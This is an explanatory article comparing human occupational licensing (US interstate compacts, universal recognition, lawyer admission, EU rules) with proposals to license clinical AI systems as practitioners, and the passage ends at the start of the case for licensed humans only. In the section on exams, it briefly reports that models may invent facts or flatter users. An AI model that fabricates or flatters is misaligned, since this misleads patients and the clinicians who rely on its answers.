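# Should AI assistants be licensed in each jurisdiction, as doctors, lawyers and counselors are?

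## How professionals are licensed, and how a license crosses a border

Occupational licensing makes it illegal to do a certain kind of work without the government's permission. Doctors and lawyers need a license almost everywhere, and counselors need one in every US state. Licenses are issued by states in the United States, by provinces in Canada, and by national authorities or professional bodies acting for them in most of Europe. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now give the public medical, legal and psychological advice, mostly without a license.

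People disagree about how to regulate AI that gives professional advice. Some would license the AI system as a practitioner. Others would reserve professional advice for licensed humans. A third group would have a regulator approve AI once, as a product, for the whole market. A fourth would leave AI advice unlicensed. All four groups argue by comparison with the existing licensing system for human professionals.

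### License, certification and registration

Someone who treats patients without a medical license commits unauthorized practice, a civil or criminal offense even if the treatment was good. This legal ban distinguishes licensing from certification and registration. Certification is voluntary. A body tests people and vouches for those who pass, but others may still do the work. Medical specialty certificates are an example. The *FSMB Census of Licensed Physicians in the United States, 2024* (2025), a count by the Federation of State Medical Boards, found that 84% of licensed doctors held one, and the other 16% may still practice medicine. Registration requires only that a person give the government a name, an address and perhaps a fee. The government keeps a list without testing anyone. Some laws add title protection, which lets only license holders use a title such as "psychologist".

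The terms "license", "registration" and "certificate" are not used consistently. A British doctor joins a "register", but only after training and checks that an American would call licensing. A "certificate" that the law makes compulsory is also in effect a license. *Characterizing the credentialed bachelor's-level behavioral health support workforce* (Lombardi, Zerden and Gaiser, 2026) surveyed the credentials that US states offer to mental-health workers with a bachelor's degree and found 20 licenses and certificates in nine states. Only two were called licenses, although the survey defined a credential as a qualification that the role requires.

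### The life of a license

A license begins with accredited training. The Counseling Compact sets the minimum that participating states have agreed on for counselors. It is an interstate compact, a contract among US states that each enacts as its own law (Arizona Legislature, *32-3306. Licensed professional counselors; licensure compact*). To take part, a state must require a master's degree of sixty semester hours or the same amount of graduate coursework, in subjects including ethics, diagnosis and group work. It must also require a nationally recognized exam and a period of supervised practice after the degree.

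Doctors follow a longer version of the same path. The medical compact, as Wisconsin enacted it, is open to doctors who graduated from an accredited or internationally listed medical school, passed each part of the national licensing exam within three attempts, and completed a residency, the years of supervised hospital work after medical school. It also requires a specialty certificate and a clean disciplinary record, which is more than states require for an ordinary license. Lawyers need an accredited degree and must pass a bar exam, but most states don't require supervised practice.

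Licensing authorities then check applicants' character. Applicants for the medical compact, and for a first authorization under the counseling compact, submit fingerprints for an FBI criminal records search. Bar authorities run their own "character and fitness" review, which can cover debts and past dishonesty.

A license's scope of practice sets out which acts the holder may perform and under what supervision. Independent counselors may assess, diagnose and treat. Workers with lower-level credentials may do much less. Lombardi and colleagues give two examples. In Washington State, a "behavioral health support specialist" may give brief treatments under supervision, and only to people with mild or moderate conditions. In Utah, a "behavioral health coach" may work only under supervision inside an agency. Nine of the 20 credentials in their survey restricted the worker to supervised practice.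 Five had no written scope, which leaves the supervisor to set the limits.

License holders renew at intervals, often every year or two, with a fee and proof of continuing education. Between renewals, they are held to account mainly through complaints. A patient or client writes to the licensing board, the state body that admits and disciplines license holders and is usually made up largely of members of the profession. The board investigates, hears the professional's answer and chooses a sanction. Under the counseling compact, sanctions range from monitoring and probation to limits on practice, suspension and revocation. For lawyers, the state's highest court usually holds these powers, with the bar or a disciplinary office working under it. How much this system protects the public is disputed.

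### Where remote work takes place

A license is valid only in the state that granted it. Under American health law, work done over a video call happens where the patient or client is. The medical compact, in the version before the Kentucky Legislature, calls this "the prevailing standard for licensure" and therefore places the doctor under the medical board of the patient's state. The counseling compact has the same rule for clients. The rule gives the patient a nearby board with power over the professional, and it applies rules that the patient's own legislature wrote.

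The license a professional needs depends on where the patient is during the appointment, regardless of the patient's permanent address. *Regulation and Compliance in Telemedicine* (Ivanova, Cummins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a professional licensed only in New York. A regular patient who goes to college in California may have a video visit while at home in New York, but not from the dormitory. A patient in New Jersey would have to drive into New York first. Some patients do this and hold the appointment on a phone in a parked car. Several of the paper's authors work for a telemedicine company and argue for looser rules, but their account of the law agrees with the text of the compacts.

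During the COVID-19 emergency, professionals could treat patients nationwide with a license from any state. Lawmakers let that permission lapse when the emergency ended in 2023. Doctors and patients have since challenged state licensing requirements in court without success. At the end of August 2026, a federal appeals court held that New Jersey may require out-of-state specialists to hold a New Jersey license to treat its residents remotely, and that this violates neither the doctors' nor the patients' constitutional rights (News From The States, *Out-of-state doctors need NJ license to treat residents here via telehealth*, 2026).

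One large exception is the federal Department of Veterans Affairs, which lets its health professionals who are licensed in one state treat veterans in any other. The exception covers only work within the department's system.

### Compacts for doctors, counselors and psychologists

Most US doctors hold only one license. The Federation of State Medical Boards counted 1,082,187 licensed doctors at the end of 2024, and 76% of them had just one. The share with three or more grew from under 6% in 2010 to 9% in 2024. For professionals who work across borders, states have created several forms of reciprocity, which means accepting another jurisdiction's license in whole or in part. *Trends in US State and Territory Participation in Interstate Healthcare Licensure Compacts* (2025) counted fifteen interstate compacts for health professions in April 2024. Nebraska and Utah had each joined eleven, while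 California and New York had joined none.

The Interstate Medical Licensure Compact speeds up applications for separate state licenses. The commission that runs it, the IMLCC, states that "there is no IMLCC license", though writers sometimes describe the compact as one license for many states. IMLCC's *Information for Physicians* describes the procedure, which starts with a "state of principal license". This must be a member state where the doctor holds a full license and also lives, has an employer or does at least a quarter of the work; if none of these three ties applies, tax residence can serve instead. That state's board checks the doctor's education, exams and criminal record and issues a letter of qualification, valid for a year. The doctor then picks other member states and pays each one's license fee, plus $700 for the application. Each state's board issues its own license, usually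 within days, because it doesn't have to verify the diplomas again.

By 2025 the compact had 43 members and had issued about 140,000 licenses. It issued 20,804 of them in the year to March 2025, far fewer than the 146,000 new licenses of all kinds that state boards granted in 2024.

Every state that licenses a doctor through the medical compact can discipline that doctor, because each license is a full one. If the principal state revokes or suspends its license, all the doctor's compact licenses automatically take the same status, and each state must then decide whether to restore its own. If another member state revokes or suspends its license, the doctor's licenses in the remaining states are suspended for 90 days while their boards investigate.

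The Counseling Compact lets counselors practice in other member states without a second license. A counselor holds a license in the home state, defined as the state of primary residence, and applies for a "privilege to practice" in each other member state where their clients are. The privilege has the legal force of a license there. The other state may charge a fee and test the counselor on local law, but it otherwise accepts the home state's judgment of training and competence. The counselor must follow the other state's practice rules, and its board can fine the counselor or withdraw the privilege. Only the home state can act against the license itself, and when it does, the counselor loses the privileges in all other states. A counselor who has had a restriction on any license in the past two years cannot get a privilege.

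The Counseling Compact opened applications on September 30, 2025, at first only between Arizona and Minnesota. The Compact's *Missouri Now Live* (2026) reports that Pennsylvania became the fortieth member state in July 2026 and that about 3,000 privileges existed by early fall. But a state that has passed the compact into law may still be unable to issue privileges. Missouri was the eleventh state to begin, on October 19, 2026. According to the Compact, the other 29 member states and the District of Columbia still have work to do, such as getting FBI approval for background checks, setting fees and setting up computer systems that can exchange license data.

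The psychologists' compact, PSYPACT, goes further by having a joint commission of the member states grant an authority to practice by video in all of them, so a psychologist does not apply state by state. A second authority permits in-person visits for up to 30 days a year in each state. PSYPACT's *Commission News* (2025) reported 43 participating jurisdictions in October 2025, with 14,672 authorizations for remote work and 840 for visits.

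Location still matters under the psychology compact. Psychologists must know and obey the law of each state where their patients are. DC Health, the District of Columbia's health department, lists physical presence in the home state as a condition of remote practice. If a psychologist holds several licenses, the home state is whichever licensing state the psychologist is in during the session, according to the statute reproduced in Trellis' *Psychology Interjurisdictional Compact Act*. Discipline is divided much as it is for counselors. According to the Maryland General Assembly's *PSYPACT Summary*, the home state acts against the license, and the receiving state acts against the authority to practice within its borders.

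Nurses have the simplest and oldest arrangement. A nurse with a multistate license from their home state may work in every member state without applying again. Ivanova and colleagues count 41 member states.

### Universal recognition

A state can also accept outside licenses without a contract. Arizona passed the first broad law of this kind in 2019, and more than twenty states have followed. These laws typically require state boards to license anyone who has held a license elsewhere for at least a year, at the same level of practice, with no discipline or open complaint. The new state issues its own license, and its board has full power over it. Some of these laws keep an older test and accept only licenses whose requirements are "substantially equivalent", a standard Louisiana has long applied to doctors.

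The *Trends* survey objects that such one-sided acceptance gives a board no way to learn of later discipline in another state. This seems too strong for doctors, because the Federation of State Medical Boards keeps a national file of disciplinary actions that boards can consult. But a recognition law does not give a suspension the automatic effect it has under a compact.

Arizona's law, as passed, was also limited to people who take up residence in the state, so it did not help professionals who worked by video from elsewhere. Several later laws dropped the residence condition.

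### Lawyers

Lawyers have no interstate compact, and universal recognition laws mostly don't cover them, because courts rather than legislatures control admission to the bar. The courts have created their own ways for lawyers licensed in one state to practice in another.

Most states have adopted the Uniform Bar Examination, a common test written by the National Conference of Bar Examiners, so a new lawyer who takes it in one of them can submit the score to another. Each state still decides the passing score, how old a score can be, and whether the applicant's character is satisfactory. An experienced lawyer can seek admission "on motion", without an exam. The American Bar Association (ABA), the profession's national body, recommends this for lawyers who have practiced for three of the past five years, and many states offer it on roughly those terms. California has long required experienced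 lawyers from other states to take an exam instead.

A court can admit a lawyer licensed elsewhere for a single case, a procedure known as *pro hac vice*. The court usually requires a local lawyer to join the case.

ABA Model Rule 5.5 is a template for what a lawyer from elsewhere may do in a state without being admitted there, and most states have enacted some version of it. The lawyer may provide legal services temporarily if a local lawyer takes an active part, if the work relates to a case or arbitration, or if it grows out of the lawyer's practice at home. The lawyer may not open an office or maintain any other "systematic and continuous presence" in the state. According to the ABA's commentary, a presence can be continuous even if the lawyer is never physically there.

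In health care the client's location determines which license is needed, but in law much also depends on which state's law the advice concerns and where the lawyer seeks clients. A lawyer in Ohio, for example, may advise a longstanding Ohio client who is spending the winter in Florida. In 2020 the ABA ethics committee's Formal Opinion 495 concluded that lawyers may generally work from a home in a state where they have no license if they practice only the law of the states that admitted them, do not present themselves as local lawyers, and are not forbidden to do so by the state they work from.

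### The European Union

In the European Union, by contrast, a 2005 directive requires each member country to accept a doctor's qualification from any other if it meets an agreed minimum for basic medical training of at least five years and 5,500 hours. The doctor still registers with the host country's authority, which may check that the doctor speaks the language but may not test the doctor's medical knowledge again.

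A lawyer from one EU member state can settle in another under their home-country title and advise on local law from the first day. After three years of regular practice in that law, they can join the local profession without an aptitude test. Courts may limit what they can do alone. A French *avocat* in Berlin, for instance, may have to work alongside a German lawyer when representing a client in a German court.

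The European Union's rule on remote medicine is the opposite of the American one. Its 2011 directive on patients' rights treats a video consultation as taking place where the provider is established, so a patient in Vienna who consults a doctor in Munich receives care under German rules. This system depends on each country trusting the others' training and supervision, and it took decades of common legislation to build.

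### Local practice requirements

States that recognize each other's licenses often still impose conditions tied to place. These are the usual conditions, with the reasons their defenders give.

- A local-law exam. States differ on when a counselor must break confidentiality, report abuse or have a patient held for treatment, and a professional trained elsewhere may not know the local answer. The Counseling Compact lets each state keep such a test, and a medical board may ask for one after it has issued a compact license.
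- Residence. In the compacts, it settles which state holds the main file and acts first on misconduct. New Hampshire once required its lawyers to live in the state, on the ground that residents would know local rules better, behave more ethically and be on hand for court. The US Supreme Court rejected those reasons in 1985 and struck the requirement down.
- A local office. New York long demanded one of lawyers who lived elsewhere, so that opponents and courts had a place to deliver legal papers. A federal appeals court upheld the demand in 2016.
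- A local colleague. The lawyer who joins an outsider's case knows the court's procedure, and the judge can hold that lawyer responsible after the outsider has gone home.
- A visit in person. Congress imposed this in 2008 for prescriptions of controlled drugs, after online pharmacies had sold opioids to people whom no doctor had examined. Regulators waived it during the pandemic and then repeatedly extended the waiver.
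- A fee in every state. Boards live largely on fees, and each wants the people it supervises to pay for the supervision.

The exam tests the professional's knowledge, while the requirement for an office or a local colleague mainly keeps somebody within reach of a court or board.

### A client moves

Suppose a counselor who lives and is licensed in Ohio sees a client every week by video. The client takes a job in another state and wants to continue the sessions.

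If the new state has no agreement with Ohio, the sessions must stop on the day the client arrives, unless the counselor already holds a license there. The counselor can apply for one by sending transcripts, exam scores and official verifications to the state's board, which may count supervised hours differently from Ohio's. Until the board grants the license, any session is unauthorized practice, however long the two have worked together. The client can find a new counselor or, if the border is close, drive back to Ohio for each appointment.

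If the client has moved to Tennessee, the compact applies, since Ohio and Tennessee both issue privileges. The counselor applies online and pays $30 to the commission plus Tennessee's own fee. According to the Counseling Compact's *Compact License Application*, the counselor doesn't need to send transcripts or exam scores but must pass a test on local law if the state has one. *The Counseling Compact*, a Q&A from the National Board for Certified Counselors, says a decision comes within minutes or by the next business day. Tennessee law then governs the sessions. The privilege expires with the Ohio license and must be renewed separately. If the client spends a month with family in a third state, the counselor needs a privilege there too.

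Small changes to the facts would rule out the compact. A counselor who worked on an Ohio license but lived in Kentucky could not use the Ohio license for the compact, because only a license from the state of residence counts. A recent graduate still under supervision could not use the compact either. If the client had chosen a member state that is not yet ready, the counselor would have to file an ordinary application.

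Universal recognition helps the counselor more in some states than in others. Under a law like Arizona's original one, the counselor could get a license quickly only by moving to the client's new state, which is little help to a counselor who stays in Ohio. Where the law has no residence condition, the counselor can apply from Ohio and receive a full second license based on the first. The counselor then avoids a dispute over whether their training qualifies, but has to renew two licenses, meet two sets of continuing education requirements and answer to two boards with full power to discipline.

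### What an AI assistant is

Every rule above attaches to one person, the counselor, who has one home and one record. An AI assistant instead involves a model, a developer and a deployer. The model is the trained software that produces the answers, and the developer is the company that trains it. The deployer is the company or institution that offers the public a service built on the model and adds its own instructions, sources and limits. OpenAI is both developer and deployer of ChatGPT. A hospital that uses another company's model on its patient website is only a deployer, and a counseling app may run the same model with different instructions and give different advice. One model can therefore be used in many services, and through them advise people in all jurisdictions at once. A doctor who wanted to advise patients in every U.S. state would need a license from each one. When the developer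 changes the model, the advice can change for users in Ohio, Tennessee and Vienna on the same day.

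## The case for licensing the AI system as a practitioner

A medical device usually has one job, such as looking for tumors in lung scans, so a regulator can test it on scans with known answers and then clear it for that use. A general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, may interpret those scans, suggest a drug dose and counsel the patient, and its answers may change with the next update. Supporters of licensing AI as a practitioner argue that such a model works more like a clinician than a device. They want governments to regulate it as they do clinicians, by testing it before it practices, requiring supervision at first, limiting what it may do and continuing to check on it.

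The most detailed proposals concern medicine. Two groups of academics want a national license, and a think tank has written a model law for states. They disagree about who should issue the license, who should hold it and how soon a company should get one.

### Why device rules fit general-purpose models badly

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical programs as "software as a medical device". It has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools under these rules, mostly for narrow tasks. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and colleagues, 2025) argues that the rules do not suit generative AI, which can compose new answers to almost any request.

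*From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarizes the reasons supporters give for licensing. The FDA reviews a program once and assumes it will stay much the same, but developers often retrain and adjust generative models. The FDA also clears a device for a stated use, and nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. Finally, the rules are written for a single manufacturer. A hospital's AI tool may combine one company's model, another's adjustments and a third's plug-ins, which makes it unclear who answers to the FDA.

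Most generative AI for clinicians doesn't go through FDA device review. A 2016 law exempts software that helps clinicians decide but does not make the diagnosis itself. Medscape's *Should The FDA Require "Clinical Licensure" of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026) reports that nearly all AI platforms claim this exemption. *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026) reported in April that the FDA had not yet authorized any generative model. A license would therefore mostly cover tools that no regulator now reviews.

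Bressman, an internist at the University of Pennsylvania, also appeals to history. American states began licensing doctors in the late nineteenth century, when patients faced unevenly trained practitioners and dubious remedies. In 1910 the Flexner Report, a survey of North American medical schools, showed how much the quality of teaching varied, and reformers then standardized it. Bressman thinks clinical AI is at the stage medicine was at before those reforms, because companies choose their own benchmarks, persuade regulators that these are good enough, and promise to study performance after release.

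Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) responded sympathetically to the 2025 proposal in an accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that generative models work with probabilities rather than fixed rules, so the models' errors can resemble human ones, such as gaps in knowledge or lapses in judgment. Licensing systems already deal with people who make such errors by supervising them more closely on some tasks than on others.

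### The first proposal, step by step

Bressman and colleagues match each stage of a clinician's career with an equivalent for AI. Their closest precedents are physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who often work under a doctor's supervision or in formal collaboration with one. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's institute for health economics, published the comparison below.

1. Exams. The developer applies for a "core license" for its base model and names the abilities that the license should cover. The model then takes "AI national board examinations", technical tests with a minimum score for each ability.
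2. Residency. The model works under supervision in accredited "implementation centers", which would be health systems with experience in AI.
3. Scope of practice. The license lists the tasks the model may do, for which patients and with how much autonomy. It might, for example, let a model answer questions about lab results by itself but require a clinician's approval for an antibiotic dose.
4. Local credentialing. Each health system's AI committee decides which of the licensed tasks the model may do there. The committee tracks the results and can withdraw a task or switch the model off. Hospitals already do something similar with doctors, who need a hospital's permission to perform particular procedures in it.
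5. Yearly retesting. The model takes updated versions of the tests every year, and the board reviews data on its clinical performance.
6. Discipline. A "digital board" receives complaints. It can put a model on probation, order a patch or extra guardrails, and suspend or revoke the license. A public database lists the disciplined models and the plans for correcting them.
7. Liability. When a model has only a restricted license, or does higher-risk work, the supervising clinician and the institution are liable for harm. As it gains autonomy, liability moves to the developer.

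Yearly retesting is stricter than the rules for doctors, who can renew a license without taking another exam.

The seventh step makes developers liable for malpractice when their system is granted autonomy, which gives them a reason to be careful about asking for it. Bressman and colleagues expect that clear liability rules would also let insurers cover AI, but they foresee autonomy mainly in lower-risk work. For the most dangerous tasks, then, clinicians and hospitals would still pay for errors made by a model they did not build.

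Ideally, a new federal board would run this system. Bressman and colleagues also describe a version that uses existing bodies. The FDA would assess models before release, so developers would not have to apply to 50 state authorities. State medical boards would handle continuing oversight and discipline, and a federal body would keep their standards aligned.

### A federal license for autonomous AI

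Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel (2026), in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*, endorse licensing AI systems that make decisions about care without a clinician reviewing each case, and they connect this to the shortage of doctors. Bergman told Penn LDI in an interview that AI can help existing clinicians see more patients only up to a limit, and that heavier patient loads may worsen burnout. Bergman argued that only autonomous systems can make up for a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians.

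Supporters also cite direct comparisons between AI and doctors. In August 2026, Medical Economics described a study in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians, who reviewed 302 of the cases, did so 15.9% of the time.

Bergman illustrated the proposal with a clinic in a rural area that has lost most or all of its physicians. Before the clinic could use an AI system for primary care, the system would have to score at or above the median of recent human test-takers on all three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and on any relevant specialty exams. The median is well above the passing score. The system would then see a set number of patients at the clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases.

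If the system did well enough, it would receive a license for a defined scope in that setting. It might take patients' histories and recommend next steps but still need a clinician to prescribe. The license would need renewal after a year or two, with monitoring in between. A patient who now waits weeks for an appointment could have an online visit with the system. It would resolve routine problems during the visit and refer anything serious or outside its scope to a human.

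Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services to issue these licenses, funded by developers' fees. Residency and hospital accreditors and the specialty boards would help the office set its standards. Its certification would bind the states, so no state could re-examine a model's competence. States would keep control of scope of practice, supervision, enforcement, transparency and insurance coverage. Congress would have to displace some state law to divide authority this way.

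Bergman would still have each health system test a licensed model on its own patients. Bergman cited the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used program for predicting a dangerous reaction to infection. Its vendor had reported good performance, but Bergman concluded from the case that such reports do not guarantee good results at a particular hospital.

The two academic groups disagree about exams. Bressman wrote, less than two weeks before Bergman's paper appeared, that passing a board-style exam was "no longer a meaningful benchmark". A model may do very well on test questions and still invent facts, flatter the user or give erratic answers in real use. Bressman wants tests designed to detect those faults. The "AI national board examinations" in the 2025 proposal are named after the doctors' exams but would test a model on each ability the license would cover. Bergman's plan keeps the doctors'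 own exams as the first requirement and relies on the supervised period to catch what they miss.

### The Cicero Institute's state license

The state-level proposal, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026, August 17 version), is a complete bill for state legislators to introduce. It comes from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the software company Palantir. The bill would license companies as a new type of health care provider, the "AI Augmented & Autonomous Service Provider". Companies that offer a covered service without the license would face daily fines.

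Whether a service needs a license depends on what the AI does and how serious the patient's condition is. "Informational" AI gives information without suggesting a specific clinical action. "Advisory" AI suggests diagnoses or treatments to a clinician or directly to a patient, who then decides. "Supervised autonomous" AI carries out a clinical action while a licensed human can intervene, and "fully autonomous" AI acts without a human supervising each case. The codes L1 to L3 in the table show how much autonomy the license permits.

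| Patient's condition | Informational | Advisory | Supervised autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | Exempt | Exempt | L2 if it orders drugs, tests or devices; otherwise exempt | L3 |
| Chronic or non-critical | Exempt | Exempt | L2 | L3 |
| Critical or time-sensitive | Exempt | L1 if people rely on it in place of independent judgment; otherwise exempt | L2 | L3 |

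A further level, L0, is for exempt services whose operators want a license anyway, for example to bill insurers.

The act's exemptions are broad. A chatbot that suggests treatment options to someone with stable diabetes, and leaves the choice to that person, is advisory AI for a chronic condition and needs no license. Much of the medical advice people now get from general-purpose assistants would stay unlicensed. The license matters mainly for services that take actions such as ordering a test or prescribing a drug. Services at L2 and L3 could prescribe any drug within their approved scope except controlled substances.

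An applicant must show malpractice insurance comparable to a human specialist's and post a bond of at least $50,000. L2 and L3 services also need a physician as medical director. The state has 30 days to check that the application is complete and another 90 to decide, or 120 if the plan needs a full research-ethics review. If the state misses the deadline, the applicant automatically receives a provisional license once it swears that it meets the minimum requirements. That license lasts 90 days or until the state decides, whichever comes first.

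New licenses are provisional and place the company in a regulatory sandbox, a program with special terms and close monitoring. The Institute's summary describes this period as two years, but in the legal text two years is the minimum, which the state can shorten for a company that has clearly met the benchmarks. To get a full license, the service must perform at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider" in the same specialty. It must then report on its performance every year.

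During the provisional period, the state may limit where the service operates and how many patients it takes, and may require physicians to review a set number of cases. The limits on location and patient numbers do not apply to a patient who consents and has a physician's referral or statement, if that patient lives in an area short of health professionals, has several chronic conditions, or cannot get a timely appointment with a suitable clinician. In a rural state, this exception could cover many of the people the limits were meant to keep out of an early trial.

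The act's reciprocity rules resemble universal recognition for human professionals. A company in good standing in another state's sandbox can enter this state's by applying, if this state considers the two programs substantially similar. A company with an unrestricted authorization in another state gets a license without repeating the provisional period, unless that state protects patients materially less well, the company is in disciplinary trouble, or it wants more autonomy than that state allowed. A license from one state could therefore make it easier for a company to get licensed in many others.

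The summary and the text also differ on insurance. According to the summary, private insurers would have to recognize the new license. The text only bars them from refusing payment solely because an AI provided a service they would cover from a human, and it explicitly does not require them to cover particular benefits.

The Institute posted version 2.1 on September 25. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), that version has the same company license, 90-day deadline and two-year provisional period. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an organization of mostly conservative state legislators, posted the same model law, titled the *Clinical AI Services Act*, as a draft for its members to debate.

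### Bills in Iowa, Idaho and Congress

In 2026, legislators in two states introduced bills based on an earlier version of the model act, and neither passed. The Iowa General Assembly's *House Study Bill 766* (2026) used the same classes of license and levels of autonomy as the model act, but was stricter in some places than the August version. It required a company that recommended its own affiliate, such as a pharmacy, to show the patient at least two unaffiliated alternatives where reasonably available, while the August text requires only that the company disclose the connection. It also required a stored copy of every version of the AI, including the underlying model. The August text waives this for parts the company cannot access, such as another developer's general-purpose model.

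House lawmakers advanced the Iowa bill in March. According to Iowa Public Radio's *House bill would expand AI use in health care* (2026), a lobbyist for the Cicero Institute was the only person to speak in favor of it. A group of independent physicians opposed it because they wanted a trained human to check the AI's work.

Idaho's bill made less progress. FastDemocracy's *H 945* (2026), a legislative tracking page, shows that the House introduced it on March 25, sent it to the Business Committee the same day and took no further action. In *House Bill 945*, an analysis for the free-market Idaho Freedom Foundation, Miller (2026) gave the bill a score of minus six because it would create a new board, new fees and new barriers to entering the market. The Cicero Institute presents its act as a way to open the market, but the act would newly restrict companies that now offer such services without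 a license.

No state appears to have enacted a license for AI practitioners as of early December 2026. Legislators did introduce more than 280 bills on AI in health care in the first half of the year, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals runs under a temporary sandbox agreement.

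A Utah draft for the 2027 session would keep autonomous clinical AI in the sandbox. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that whoever controls a system that acts before a clinician reviews its output would count as a health care provider, whom patients could sue for malpractice. AI companies would thus take on a practitioner's liability without a practitioner's license. The Cicero act is more lenient on liability. During the provisional period, it caps damages for pain and suffering and other non-economic harm, except in cases such as gross negligence.

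U.S. Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced the Healthy Technology Act, H.R. 238, in January 2025. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) explains that the bill would let AI qualify as a practitioner that can prescribe drugs, if the state authorizes it and the FDA approves it. The bill would not itself license any AI system. It went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce and was still there in April 2026, according to Bressman. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the term ends in early January 2027.

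### Where supporters disagree

The Cicero Institute wants states to issue the license because they already regulate the practice of medicine. In *Unleashing Clinical AI* (2026), a memo aimed partly at investors, the institute promises that startups could offer highly autonomous services "without waiting for multi-year federal device clearances". Bressman replies that state licensing of doctors works because every state board relies on similar national standards for training and exams. AI has no such standards yet, so each state might accept whatever a company proposes. Bergman would advise states against judging clinical competence at all.

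A state license may also protect a company less than it appears to. Utah and its partner company classify AI prescribing as the practice of medicine, which states control. Bressman argues that the AI system is also a medical device under the FDA's own guidance. The Cicero act does not authorize anything that federal law expressly prohibits, so a company with a state license could still face action by the FDA. The Healthy Technology Act would settle part of this question by requiring both state and FDA approval.

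The proposals also differ in what they would license. Bressman and colleagues would license the developer's base model. Bergman argues that the risk to patients depends on how a clinic uses the model, and so would license a system for a defined scope in a particular setting. The Cicero Institute would license the company that operates the service, even if it built the service on another company's model. The American Medical Association, the largest US doctors' organization, published a framework in October 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic, the framework uses "licensure" to mean permission to perform a defined clinical function, "not licensure to practice medicine".

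Nonalgorithmic objects to treating a company as the practitioner. A board can question a doctor about a decision and discipline that doctor personally. Under the Cicero act, software makes the decision and the company is responsible for it. The medical director, the only physician the company must have, is not automatically liable for what the AI does. The act's defenders can reply that an injured patient could sue an insured company. The Cicero Institute contrasts this with unregulated consumer apps.

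Another dispute is over who should control the rules. The Cicero Institute fears that a licensing board dominated by health professionals would keep AI out. Its August text therefore gives licensing decisions to a state official, advised by a board of nine people whom the governor appoints and can dismiss. Four are health professionals, four are experts in fields such as AI, ethics or health administration, and one represents the public.

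The board cannot make rules, but it can block any rule that materially restricts what licensed AI may do, because such a rule needs six of the nine votes and written findings of a risk to patients. The four outside experts could therefore block a restriction even if every health professional and the public member supported it. The Iowa bill let an eleven-member board grant and revoke licenses itself, but a similar two-thirds rule let the four members with technology or administrative expertise block restrictions. The Institute defends the rule as protection against professional self-interest. Nonalgorithmic answers that the two-thirds rule and the cap on damages serve the economic interests of AI companies.

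Bergman's plan gives the professions more influence, because the federal office would draw on their accrediting bodies and specialty boards to set its benchmarks. Bressman advises states that try out licensing to set clear standards themselves and not let developers dictate the terms.

### Objections from sympathetic critics

Rittenberg and colleagues call the 2025 proposal "a clever thought experiment" and find it more flexible than current regulation. They also think existing rules can handle many single-purpose tools, and they raise several problems with extending licensing to the rest.

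Somebody must check a model for its particular dangers before it reaches patients, which probably requires a central regulator. Bressman and colleagues accept this. Under their plan, either a new federal board or the FDA would assess models before release, and the license would add checks afterward. Bressman told Medscape that oversight after release matters most and is "not the strength of the FDA". The proposal is therefore better understood as an addition to central review than as a replacement for it.

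Rittenberg and colleagues also ask who would be responsible when a model causes harm. The proposal would move liability toward the developer as the model's autonomy grows. This works well at the extremes, when a clinician approves every output or when nobody does. It is less clear who should be liable when a clinician supervises hundreds of decisions and has time to check only a few. The Utah draft addresses part of this problem by defining when a clinician's review is meaningful. Checking a sample does not count, and neither does review by someone with too many outputs or too little time.

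Licensing boards might also be unable to acquire the expertise to judge AI. Medical boards know how to assess doctors, but testing a model takes different skills. Bressman and colleagues would use specialized digital boards and accredited health systems, while Bergman would fund a federal office with developers' fees. These are plausible ways to build expertise, but nobody has tried them yet. Bressman and colleagues concede that their proposal is ambitious and that many details remain open.

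Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, questioned the comparison with clinicians. McCoy told Medscape that a model can produce humanlike answers while working nothing like a person, and can do extremely well on one test but fail badly on another. An examiner can usually assume that a doctor who answers hard questions can also answer easy ones, but an AI may need a separate test for each ability. This supports Bressman's preference for testing abilities separately over Bergman's use of the doctors' exams. It also makes licensing a general-purpose model more expensive, because such a model has so many abilities to test.

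### Counseling and law

The Cicero act contains a partial equivalent for counseling. Its Class C license covers therapy, coaching and monitoring by AI that does not itself diagnose. But the act contains no exam or supervised period designed for therapy, and it does not reserve a board seat for a counselor or psychologist, whereas the Iowa bill reserved one for a psychologist.

Many legislators are moving away from licensing AI systems as practitioners. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. According to *Governing AI in Mental Health*, a review of state legislation, bills in Massachusetts, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Texas proposed real-time professional supervision or continuous monitoring of AI mental-health services.

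The medical proposals do not cover law and would be hard to copy there. The Cicero act relies on a legislature's power to create a new kind of provider, but courts control admission to the bar. Most states let new lawyers practice without a supervised period, so an AI "residency" would have no human precedent. Law also has no equivalent of the hospital committee that decides which procedures a newly hired doctor may perform.

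## The case for reserving professional advice to licensed humans

A client harmed by a therapist can sue or complain to the licensing board, which can revoke the therapist's license. The therapist is personally accountable for the decision, and must also keep the client's information confidential and put the client's interests first. An AI model has no career to lose and cannot owe anyone a duty. Some people conclude that governments should not license AI at all. They would let only licensed humans give professional advice, with AI as a tool for those humans.

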